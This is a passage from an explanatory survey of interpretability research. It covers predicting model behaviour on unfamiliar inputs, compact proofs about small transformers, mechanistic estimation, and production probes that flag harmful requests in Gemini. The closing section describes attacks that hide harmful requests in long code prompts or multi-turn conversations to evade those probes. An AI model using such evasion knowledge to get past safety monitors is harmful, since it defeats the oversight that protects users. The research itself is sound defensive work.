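Researchers agree more on how to test an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi value explanations that succeed on data that was unavailable when they were proposed. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends testing on new inputs where the proposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts should fail. Suppose every short test string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets also ends with a closing bracket. The bracket network might then be checking only the last character. The string "())(" can distinguish the two explanations because it has equal numbers but ends with an opening bracket. Such a test can succeed even without a complete causal account. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen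 Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues predicted behaviour from internal patterns that sometimes worked against it.

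## Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from internal structure

Two experiments tested whether structure that researchers find inside a network on familiar inputs can predict its behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Both succeeded to some degree, but their results seem to support conflicting explanations of why. In one, the best predictors were the parts of the network that cause its answers. In the other, by Li and colleagues, some patterns worked against the behaviour they predicted.

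### Checking whether a model still uses its mechanism

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when Meta's open language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after a change in how a task was presented. They assumed that a model that solves a task systematically will keep getting it right as long as it follows the same steps. Their method therefore tests whether the same mechanism operates on the new input, which is one premise of mechanistic extrapolation.

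One of their tasks asks whether a price lies in a range, for example whether an item at $7.00 costs between $5.00 and $12.00. Earlier research had found that a language model solves this task with two checks:

- P: is the price above the lower bound?
- Q: is the price below the upper bound?

The answer is "yes" if both are true. To find Q inside the model, the researchers look for directions in its activations that carry the result of the check. They take two prompts that the model answers correctly, a base and a source, and copy the part of the activations that lies along these directions from the source into the base. If h_b and h_s are the activations for the base and the source, and the columns of R are the directions (perpendicular and of length 1), the new activations are:

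h_new = h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b)

Suppose there are only two activations and one direction, (0.6, 0.8). With base h_b = (1, 2) and source h_s = (6, 2), the formula gives h_new = (2.8, 4.4). This matches the source along the direction, since 0.6 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 4.4 = 5.2 and 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.2. It matches the base at right angles to the direction.

The model then finishes processing the base prompt with these altered activations. Suppose the base prompt has an item at $9.50 and a range from $3.00 to $8.00, so P is true, Q is false, and the model answers "no". Copying Q from the $7.00 example, where it is true, should change the answer to "yes", even though the price in the base prompt is still $9.50. A search procedure adjusts the directions until this copying has the expected effect as often as possible. In the price task, the search located P in layers 8 to 10 and Q in layers 11 and 12, at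 the whole-number part of the item's price.

The same transplant can test a new answer. Suppose a prompt uses "£" instead of "$" and asks about an item at £14.00 and a range from £5.00 to £12.00. The model wrongly answers "yes". If the two checks had produced this answer, both would have come out true. The researchers copy Q from this prompt into the $9.50 example. If the example still gets a "no", the "yes" to the new prompt probably did not come from the usual mechanism, so they predict that it is wrong. They repeat this with k verified examples and use the share that respond as expected as a score:

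score = (examples whose answer follows the transplanted value) / k

Huang and colleagues call this counterfactual simulation. It can miss an error if the model makes the usual check but gets a clear, wrong result, because the verified examples will then follow the wrong value. Working out the expected value from the prompt instead of the model's answer would catch this mistake, but in the price task, anyone who can do that already knows the right answer.

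A "no" is harder to interpret because either check may have failed. Huang and colleagues also observed that the model may answer "no" as soon as P is false, without checking Q.

For comparison, the team trained an ordinary probe to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the end of the prompt. On familiar prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.955, better than counterfactual simulation's 0.907. When the currency sign changed, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation's fell only to 0.856. The model's own accuracy on the task fell only from 96% to 91%.

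The probe had apparently learned cues to correctness that were specific to prompts with dollar signs. Training a probe on the activations that carry the causal variables did not prevent this, as its score also fell, from 0.955 to 0.693. In this task, most of the advantage came from testing what the activations do.

### Five tasks and ten shifts

The team changed each of five tasks in two ways that left the right answers the same. The percentages are the model's accuracy:

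| Task | One change | Another change |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price in the range? (96%) | different currency sign (91%) | typing errors (80%) |
| Which of two names appears only once? (98%) | Chinese names (83%) | reworded question (71%) |
| Which country is this city in? (90%) | Japanese template (86%) | different worked examples (78%) |
| Exam questions from MMLU (65%) | options called Alfa, Bravo and so on (60%) | extra option claiming that the answer is A (55%) |
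| Pretend not to know the Harry Potter books (97%) | longer passages (96%) | reworded question (92%) |

Counterfactual simulation was the best predictor for eight of the ten changes, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The team deliberately chose changes that made the model less accurate. They also tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the results show how well the method ranks answers, not whether its scores would be calibrated at the model's real error rate.

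The city task shows how the advantage depends on the size of the shift. Each prompt gave two worked examples with cities from the same country, then asked about a city in a different one. The team varied the country in the examples:

| Country in the examples | Model's accuracy | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
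| India | 85% | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

With Vietnam, the model's confidence was as good a predictor as counterfactual simulation and took much less compute. But it got much worse as the examples made the task harder for the model, while counterfactual simulation hardly changed.

The advantage was weak on the MMLU exam questions. These cover 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, and the only step the researchers knew all the questions to share was choosing an option by its position. Checking that step can't show whether the model got the law or the algebra right. On familiar questions, counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 of the model's confidence. With the misleading extra option, counterfactual simulation was slightly ahead, at 0.810 compared with 0.770. On the longer Harry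 Potter passages, confidence was clearly better, at 0.931 compared with 0.860.

A part of the model can also have a strong causal effect on the answer and still be a poor predictor of whether the answer is correct. Among the directions that Huang and colleagues tried, those that controlled the answer more reliably generally predicted correctness better, but some directions in early layers controlled the answer almost perfectly and predicted errors poorly. They suggest that the model computes these early values easily whether or not its final answer is right. In the bracket network from the previous section, for example, a count of the opening brackets might be correct on every string, including those where the network gives the wrong answer.

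The method needs no examples of wrong answers, which may be scarce, but the model has to run again for every transplant.

### The same method on computer code

A later test had mixed results. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had language models write programs and then answer "yes" or "no" to whether each program was correct. To predict when this verdict was right, they first looked for directions in the models' activations that carry the verdict, using only programs for which it was right. They then tried counterfactual simulation, with 16 verified examples, and value probing, which takes less compute. Value probing measures the activations along these directions without changing them, and its score is highest when they clearly indicate either "yes" or "no".

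With Qwen3-Coder-30B, the value probe performed best when the programming language changed. Its AUROC was 0.09 higher than the model's own confidence achieved and on average 0.04 higher than the best non-causal method achieved. With gpt-oss-20b, no method was clearly best. No predictor of verdicts transferred reliably between a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles and one of practical programming tasks.

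Campos and colleagues found that the gain came from the located directions themselves, not from transplanting. Huang and colleagues found almost the reverse, with value probing usually the weakest of their causal methods. Both studies support looking for causal variables, but their results differ on how to use them once found.

### A counting mechanism that suggested misleading inputs

Counterfactual simulation requires the new input, because it uses the model's activations on that input. A developer may also want to know in advance which inputs will cause trouble. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model made by Anthropic, where they work.

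They studied how the model continues text with lines of a fixed width. Suppose the lines hold 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With a space, the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. The word "tin" would bring it to only 46, so it fits. The model receives tokens without any indication of their width on the page, and it works out the break in three steps:

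1. Attention heads in the early layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break.
2. Other heads compare this count with the length of earlier lines to estimate how many characters are left.
3. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the likely next word.

The team confirmed by intervention that the model uses the count. When they removed the six directions that carry most of the information about the count, the model's predictions became much worse only where a line break came next. When they replaced the activations for a count of 42 characters with average activations for other counts, they could change whether the model started a new line.

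They then looked at what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. In files that list changes to computer code, "@@" separates sections, and some heads use it instead of the previous line break. This suggested that "@@" might disrupt the count in ordinary prose. When the team inserted it into the sentence about aluminium without changing the line's length, the heads used it and the model no longer predicted the line break.

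Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from 0.79, and the break usually remained the most likely continuation. A few pairs lowered it a lot, and most of these were also associated with code or used as separators. Pairs that received more attention from the counting heads tended to lower the probability more.

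Knowing the mechanism did lead researchers to an error in the model's behaviour. But they found "@@" by watching the attention heads on more text, not by predicting it from the mechanism alone. Once someone had thought of inserting pairs of characters, trial and error would have found it too, since there were only 180 pairs to try. The experiment also doesn't measure how often the model breaks lines in the wrong place in normal use.

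### Networks that fit two rules

The second experiment, by Li and colleagues, asks which rule a network will follow when its training data fit more than one. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of up to 40 brackets. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point along the way. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j, and n is the length of the string, the rules are:

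- counting: o(n) = c(n)
- nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

Every training string satisfied both rules (equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and correct nesting) or neither, so a network could get a perfect score by using either one. The unfamiliar test strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of brackets but were badly nested. A network that only counts brackets accepts these strings, while one that checks the nesting rejects them.

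The networks differed in their number of layers and attention heads, their random initial weights, the order of the training data, and the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. Each network judged at least 99% of the familiar strings correctly. On the unfamiliar strings, 66 networks followed the counting rule perfectly, 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time, and most of the rest were in between.

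Eighteen networks instead accepted an unfamiliar string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. This rule would be right on only 75% of the familiar data, so these networks must have used another method there. No test on familiar strings could have revealed the first-bracket rule. All 18 networks had a single layer and were trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, because other single-layer networks seem to go through a similar stage and then leave it.

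### Predicting the rule from attention

To predict which rule the network follows without using unfamiliar strings, the team looked at which brackets each head attends to when the network gives its verdict. In "())(", the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones after the third character, so that position violates the nesting rule. Familiar strings such as "()))" also contain violations, although they fail the counting rule too. The researchers could therefore use familiar strings to look for heads that consistently attend more, or consistently less, to violating positions than to others. A head had to do this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position.

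Single-layer networks had no such heads and never learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head applied the rule to most unfamiliar strings. The head was a reliable but incomplete sign, because only 68% of the networks that mostly followed the rule had one.

Li and colleagues also compared this sign with general statistics about attention and with a forecast based only on how the network was built and trained. They tested all three on networks left out when fitting the forecasts. These are the AUROCs for picking out the networks that follow the nesting rule:

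| Basis of the forecast | Similar networks known | No network with the same depth and weight decay known |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A developer who has already trained many similar networks would therefore predict better from the training settings alone. The internal evidence was useful when the combination of depth and weight decay was new and the forecast from training settings was close to guessing.

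### What happened when the patterns were removed

The heads that track violations come in two main types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violating positions. Sign-matching heads do so only if the string ends on a violating position, and otherwise attend more to the non-violating ones. To test whether these patterns produce the nesting rule, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens.

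This made networks with violation-detecting heads follow the nesting rule less strictly, as one would expect if the pattern helped to produce that behaviour, but it made networks with sign-matching heads follow the rule more strictly. Sign-matching heads therefore indicate that a network follows the nesting rule, even though they make it follow the rule less strictly.

This result holds for heads classified by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When the researchers instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they did for the forecasts, removing the patterns tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. The two classifications differ because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern can predict a rule while working against it, but not that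 the successful forecasts relied mainly on such patterns.

Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but the effects on unfamiliar strings were often large. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24, perhaps partly because accuracy on familiar strings hardly changed, which leaves little variation to correlate. Li and colleagues suspect that backup parts also make up for the loss on familiar strings, but not reliably on unfamiliar ones.

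They repeated the study with 79 larger networks that turn English statements into questions. Given the sentence "My dog who doesn't sing does dance," a network that has learned to move the main clause's auxiliary verb will produce "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" One that has learned to move the first auxiliary will start with "Doesn't". In the training data, the first auxiliary always belonged to the main clause, so both rules produced the correct question.

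In 59 of the 79 networks, an attention head in the first three layers drew on the main clause's auxiliary just before the network produced the question. Of these networks, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences. The published figures imply that about 40% of the other 20 did. Design and training settings cannot explain the difference, because they were the same for all 79 networks. Although the pattern predicted which rule a network would follow, removing it changed performance on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point.

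### Does a predictor have to be a cause?

Huang and colleagues write that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. Li and colleagues disagree, and compare their approach to correlational studies in genetics, which can link two inherited traits without showing that one causes the other. They take the instrumentalist view that a description of a network is good enough if it predicts what the network does, even if nothing in the network works exactly as described.

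A falling barometer reading predicts a storm but doesn't cause it. The forecast works because air pressure affects both the reading and the weather. It fails in a pressurised aircraft cabin, where the reading no longer follows the pressure outside. A correlation between a pattern inside a network and the rule the network follows can fail in the same way if a new training method produces the pattern without the rule, so it helps to know why the two occur together.

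Causal experiments also have weaknesses. Campos and colleagues note that a transplant can change a model's output through a route the model doesn't normally use. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examines a common test of circuits, the sets of parts that researchers believe produce a behaviour. The test replaces the activations outside the circuit and measures how well the circuit still performs. When two circuits were the same size, the test sometimes gave the better rating to the one that was worse at reproducing the intact model's behaviour. This happened with all three ways of scoring the output. The study attributes it partly to the artificial conditions that the replacement creates.

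### One model or many

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to, because they involve different kinds of prediction. Huang and colleagues predict which of a single model's answers will be right, whereas Li and colleagues predict which rule each of many networks will follow. A relation that holds between individuals can be reversed within each of them. For example, fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones, even though any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying.

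Part of a network can predict its behaviour without causing it. Suppose networks with a sign-matching head reject 80% of the badly nested strings, and networks without one reject 20%. If removing the head raises the 80% to 90%, the head is still a good sign that a network follows the nesting rule. It might be a side effect of learning that rule. Li and colleagues consider this possibility, and also that the head is useful on familiar strings but malfunctions on unfamiliar ones.

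Comparisons across a population of models are naturally suited to choosing between them. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) compares networks with different training, and distinguishes this from studies that compare the layers of one network. It presents the comparison between networks as the relevant one for choosing a model.

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, tried to rank 48 image classifiers by how well they would work on pictures in an unfamiliar style. For each class, such as dogs, they extracted the circuit that recognises it in different styles and compared the circuits' structure. Their score is:

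alignment = average similarity within a class − average similarity between classes

If a network's circuits for the same class have an average similarity of 0.8 across styles, and its circuits for different classes average 0.3, its score is 0.5. On one benchmark, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the style left out, compared with 0.58 for a standard method that compares activations.

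Banerjee and colleagues prove that the ranking becomes correct as the number of sampled styles grows, but only if they assume that a network with higher accuracy on unfamiliar styles always has a higher average score. They support this assumption with the same kind of correlation the method is meant to produce. A correlation of 0.88 is strong evidence for a general tendency, but it doesn't show that the assumption holds for every pair of networks.

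The correlation of 0.24 and the heads that changed type both concern what happens inside a single network when its inputs change, so they are a problem for any method that locates a mechanism on familiar inputs and relies on it being in the same place on new ones. Counterfactual simulation is partly protected, because a transplant will usually fail if the located directions no longer carry the variable. But the method will then predict an error even if the model has reached the right answer through a backup mechanism.

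### Scale and prior knowledge

The clearest results come from the smallest networks. The bracket networks have at most 153,000 weights and the question networks about 19 million, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 8 billion. Li and colleagues expect their approach to be harder to apply to larger models, where a single head has a less distinct role. They also had hundreds of networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs they could check. A company with one large model has no similar set of networks, and training hundreds of large models would be extremely expensive.

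Huang and colleagues repeated the city task, without a shift, on a model with 13 billion weights. Counterfactual simulation had an AUROC of 0.877 when they extracted the country from the model's reply, but only 0.608 when they used the probabilities of the first tokens. They did not run the method on a model with 70 billion weights because it required too much computing power. The line-break study shows that researchers can trace a mechanism in a commercial model, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that their approach takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult when the quantities are unknown or hard to describe. They also suspect that the mechanism was unusually clear because the model is very good at breaking lines.

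All these studies also depended on knowing what to look for. Huang and colleagues took the steps of each task from earlier research, and Li and colleagues chose training data that fit two rules they already had in mind. Li's team did not expect the first-bracket rule, which they found by running the networks on unfamiliar strings. For a request such as "give this customer good advice", nobody has a list of the steps a model should take or the rules it might have learned instead.

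Huang and colleagues hope that automated tools will propose such steps, and the exam questions show that even partial knowledge gives some predictive power. Lee and colleagues point to a measure that requires less knowledge of the task. The measure is whether a model's internal representations stay the same when the input changes in small ways that should not matter, though someone still has to decide which changes those are.

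## Proofs and estimates computed from a network's weights

A mathematical proof about a network covers every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tested, whereas a forecast based on tests or on a few of the network's internal parts can always be wrong about the next input.

The simplest way to prove how accurate a network is on a set of inputs is to run it on all of them and count the right answers. This requires no understanding of the network, but it works only for small sets. If an input consists of four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ or about 16.8 million inputs, which a computer can check. Each further position multiplies the total by 64, so ten positions give more than a billion billion inputs.

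### A proof that uses the mechanism

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether knowing a network's mechanism can replace most of this checking. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

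The head attends more to larger numbers, and raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.44. The head then copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their attention. With the input 5, 20, 17, 3, the number 20 gets about 41 times as much attention as 17 and 98% of the total, so the network outputs 20. The last number also affects the output without passing through the head, but this effect is small.

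To turn this account into a proof, the researchers write a program that reads a network's weights and calculates a number b. They then prove, for every network of this design, that:

b ≤ true accuracy

Running the program on a network therefore proves that the network's accuracy is at least b. The account of the mechanism is used only to choose which shortcuts the program takes. If the network works in some other way, b may be too low to be useful, but it will still be a valid lower bound.

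Gross and colleagues created 102 of these proof strategies. One checks every input, one works with combinations of three numbers, and the other 100 work mostly with pairs:

1. **Three numbers.** The program considers the largest number, the last number and one distractor (any other number in the list). Each distractor pushes the output towards a wrong answer by its own amount, so a mixture can do no more harm than filling the same positions with the worst one. Instead of 5, 20, 17, 3, the program can check inputs such as 5, 20, 5, 3 and 17, 20, 17, 3. It also assumes the least favourable order. This leaves at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations, with a few cases for each.
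2. **Pairs.** A distractor far below the largest number gets hardly any attention, so its exact value matters little. The program therefore groups all distractors that are at least a certain gap below the largest number and assumes the worst for the whole group. If the network would still answer correctly, every input in the group counts as right. Otherwise they all count as wrong, even if the network gets most of them right.

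Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Three numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs, without the averaging step | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The three-number proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than checking every input, and the guarantee is less than five percentage points lower.

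The averaging step in the last row shows how understanding a network can improve a proof without making it much longer. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another part subtracts y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0. A program that finds the lowest value of each part separately gets 0 and −10, which add up to −10, because it uses a different value of y for each part. Someone who knows that both parts vary mainly with y can avoid this mistake by combining their shared variation before finding the lowest value.

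The strategies also work on longer lists. Gross and colleagues tested them on another 604 networks, including some trained on lists of 20 numbers. Checking every list of 20 would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. The three-number proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### How small errors add up

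No account of a mechanism matches the weights exactly, and a proof has to allow for the differences. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, because most of them cancel, but in the worst case they add up to 1. Unless the researchers can show why the errors cancel, the proof has to assume the worst case.

This problem weakened the shortest proofs. The attention scores come from multiplying four weight matrices. When Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remainders looked like noise. In the network they studied most closely, multiplying the remainders together shows that they change the difference between two scores by at most 1.85, which is small because the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7. But the shortest proofs cannot include this multiplication because it takes too long.

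A simple bound based on the overall size of each remainder limits the error to 2,732. A more careful method lowers the bound to 97, which is still too large to distinguish two numbers 13 apart. Doing part of the multiplication lowers it to 7.9. When the program used the method that gives 97, which takes less computation, the accuracy it could prove for this network fell from 64% to 29%.

Error bounds get looser as a network gets more layers, because each layer can magnify the errors it receives. *BlockCert* (2025) bounds the error of a simplified copy of each block of a transformer, then combines these bounds using a limit L on how much a block can magnify an error. If each of twelve blocks adds an error of 0.01, the total is at most 0.12 when L is 1, but can reach about 41 when L is 2. Nobody can currently prove that L is at most 1 for every block of a real transformer on all inputs, so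 *BlockCert* assumes it. The paper measures the block errors on a set of test prompts and states that it gives no guarantee for all inputs.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across layers. If so, better interpretability research would not remove the problem.

### Proofs as a test of explanations

A failed proof can still show that an explanation is incomplete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. The 120 possible rearrangements give 14,400 possible inputs. Two teams had proposed contradictory mechanisms for this task, the ones that Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention.

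The team developed a new explanation and tested it on 100 networks. For each network, a program builds an idealised copy that follows the explanation exactly. The explanation implies a symmetry, so running the copy on one input is enough to find the margin by which the right answer outscores the others on every input. The program then calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the copy's. If the right answer leads by 5 in the copy and the differences can reduce that margin by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer.

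The method took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but proved nothing for about half. The team found that many of the networks where it failed departed from the explanation, for instance by lacking some of the expected parts.

A proof based on one of the older explanations gave a bound of 0% for every network. Interventions had not exposed this explanation's weakness. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the explanation can't hold, the results went in the same direction as before. The researchers caution that a bound of zero is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may have been too pessimistic.

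Proofs also show which parts of a network an explanation leaves out. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Earlier work had described one layer by listing its output for every input, which doesn't explain how the layer works and becomes impossible for large input sets. The paper instead explains the layer as approximating an integral, much as one can estimate an area by adding up thin strips. According to Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, this explanation lets them bound the error in linear time, meaning that the work grows in proportion to the size of the problem.

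### The largest networks so far

For larger networks, researchers have proved only narrower statements. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the 124-million-weight and 355-million-weight versions of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. For a given sentence, they tried to prove that an attention head would keep attending most to the same token if every number in the sentence's embedding could change by up to a small amount ε.

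Earlier research had identified two heads in the smaller model that detect repeated names. With ε = 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues could certify one head on all 60 test sentences but the other on only one. This is a real difference between the heads, but the guarantee covers very little because the certified region around a sentence contains no other sentence. By the team's calibration, even a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the way to the nearest different token.

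Certificates for deeper layers are also weaker than strict proofs because they rely on a sampled estimate of the error, enlarged by a safety factor. In the larger model, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bounded how far sparse autoencoders and similar interpretable stand-ins can depart from the model they describe under changes that occur in real text, such as replacing words with synonyms. In GPT-2, the discrepancy grew in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger discrepancies there, so the increase is not just a weakness of the proof.

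Retraining one autoencoder with the proof in mind reduced its error bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to remain among the strongest after synonym replacements. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2, whose next-token prediction changed after 21% of single-synonym replacements. Their verifier also can't follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so they built a separate set of activations for each layer.

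### Estimates without a guarantee

Estimating what the errors will typically do is one way to avoid worst-case assumptions. Researchers call this mechanistic estimation when they calculate the estimate from the network's weights instead of from samples of its behaviour. Unlike activation extrapolation, it doesn't require running the network on any inputs.

Take a single unit with two independent inputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weights are 0.6 and 0.8, and the unit replaces negative results with zero (a ReLU). The weighted sum has a variance of 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the average output is:

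1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

This takes one line of arithmetic, whereas sampling would take about 340,000 runs of the unit to reach a typical error of 0.001.

In later layers, the values are no longer independent or normally distributed, so the calculation becomes approximate. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) handles this with cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher orders describe departures from a normal distribution. The method updates the cumulants layer by layer until it reaches the output. Tracking more orders takes longer but usually makes the estimate more accurate.

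The team, from the Alignment Research Center, tested this on fully connected networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. "More efficiently than sampling" means that the method has a lower mean squared error for the same number of arithmetic operations. With 256 units per layer, the best versions had these results:

- With two hidden layers, they were about 1,000 times better than sampling. Sampling would need about 1,000 times as many runs to match them, and its typical error on the same budget is about 32 times as large.
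- With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times better.
- With eight hidden layers, they became worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

The team proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough required error, sampling needs more computation than their method by a factor proportional to the number of units per layer. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, though the experiments used ReLUs. The comparison also counts arithmetic operations rather than running time, and the current code spends most of its running time on steps that involve few of those operations.

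The method was especially good at estimating rare events. One test estimated the probability that an output of a four-layer network exceeded a threshold. With a budget equivalent to about 5,700 samples, the relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities down to about 1 in 570,000. Unlike importance sampling, the method doesn't have to find inputs that produce the event.

### Why trained networks are harder

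These results depend on the weights being random. In a wide random network, most units are only weakly correlated, and the effects that the method leaves out tend to cancel. The theorem bounds the average error over many random networks, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular one.

Training can remove this cancellation, for example by making many of the contributions to a unit have the same sign on certain inputs. An estimate that treats the weights as random would miss the structure that training created.

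Wu, Lecomte and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The small network learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on samples. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights stopped being random. To fix this, they propose splitting the weights into a structured part and a random part, probably using a record of the training process, but they have not yet developed a method for doing so.

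### What someone still has to specify

A proof holds only for the property and inputs in its statement. The 95.3% guarantee for the number networks assumes that all inputs are equally likely. Like any failure rate, it depends on the mix of inputs, and only a guarantee of 100% would hold for every mix of inputs in the set. A network could fail on about 790,000 inputs and still meet the 95.3% guarantee. Checking every input shows that the networks fail on about 13,000 on average, but nobody can check every input for longer lists.

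Unlike the number task, the painkiller claim has no exact definition of a right answer, because two pharmacists have to judge whether a reply could put someone in hospital. Proving the claim would require replacing their judgement with a formula, and "harmful" has no formal definition. A developer could use a classifier that labels replies as harmful, but a proof would then show only that the classifier will rarely apply that label. If the classifier misses dangerous advice in unusual wording, the proof will not show this.

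Some useful properties are easier to define, such as a company's requirement that an assistant never issue a payment above £100 without an approval code. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues mention board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as areas where both the inputs and the measure of success can be defined exactly. They consider it an open problem to extend their method to inputs known only through examples, as conversations usually are.

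Even an exact proof may not fully apply to the running system. Gross and colleagues treat weights as exact real numbers in parts of their reasoning, but computers round them. They expect existing techniques to handle the difference but leave that to future work.

### Can this reach large models?

This work is worth continuing mainly because proofs test explanations more strictly than most other methods do. An explanation has to account for enough of the network to make checking faster, and whatever it leaves out weakens the guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four families of interpretability methods and judged compact proofs promising because they take into account many qualities of a good explanation. Estimates from weights could also help developers train networks to avoid dangerous events that never appear in their samples.

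The evidence suggests that these methods will be hard to scale. The compact proofs cover only one-layer networks, and even there Gross and colleagues could not find a much shorter way to check how the attention head copies numbers. They point out that engineers have formally verified very few large software projects, none of them comparable to a large transformer. Current language models have many layers, and as layers are added, worst-case errors multiply and the cumulant method loses its advantage.

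Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether their approach will scale, and argue that the obstacles to proofs are really obstacles to understanding networks. That is a fair defence of the research, but it gives little help to someone who has to judge a large model now. The Alignment Research Center team conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can match any other way of estimating a network's behaviour, provided the researchers also know how training produced the weights. If so, someone could, for example, estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. The team calls this conjecture bold, and so far has results only for random networks.

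## Probes and trait directions in large language models

Nobody can yet prove much about a large language model, but developers can read its activations with little extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. They usually use a linear probe. Google already uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them and estimates that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check the same prompts.

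### How a linear probe works

Building a simple probe takes four steps:

1. Collect prompts and label each one as harmful or harmless.
2. Run the language model on them and record a list of activations xⱼ for each token j at one of the middle layers.
3. Find the weights w and the constant b that make the formula below fit the labels best.
4. Choose a threshold on separate prompts, and flag any new prompt whose probability is above it.

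For a prompt with n tokens, the formula is:

s = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s + b)))

If b is −1 and each token of a 20-token harmful request contributes w·xⱼ = 3, then s is 3 and the probability is 88%. The threshold depends on which mistakes matter most. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

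A probe is a predictor like the fish equation, but its descriptors are activations instead of log Kow. Its applicability domain depends on the labelled examples used to fit w and b, regardless of how much text the language model was trained on. A new kind of input may produce activations unlike any in those examples, or similar activations that go with a different outcome. A forecast based on a model's internals can therefore still be an extrapolation. For example, the probe in Huang and colleagues' price task performed much worse when the currency sign changed.

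### Long prompts and long conversations

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes without any long prompts, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens take so much memory. They then tested them on long prompts in which someone had put a harmful request before, inside or after a large amount of computer code. They also tested conversations that begin innocently and turn malicious over several turns. The table shows some of the results:

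| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
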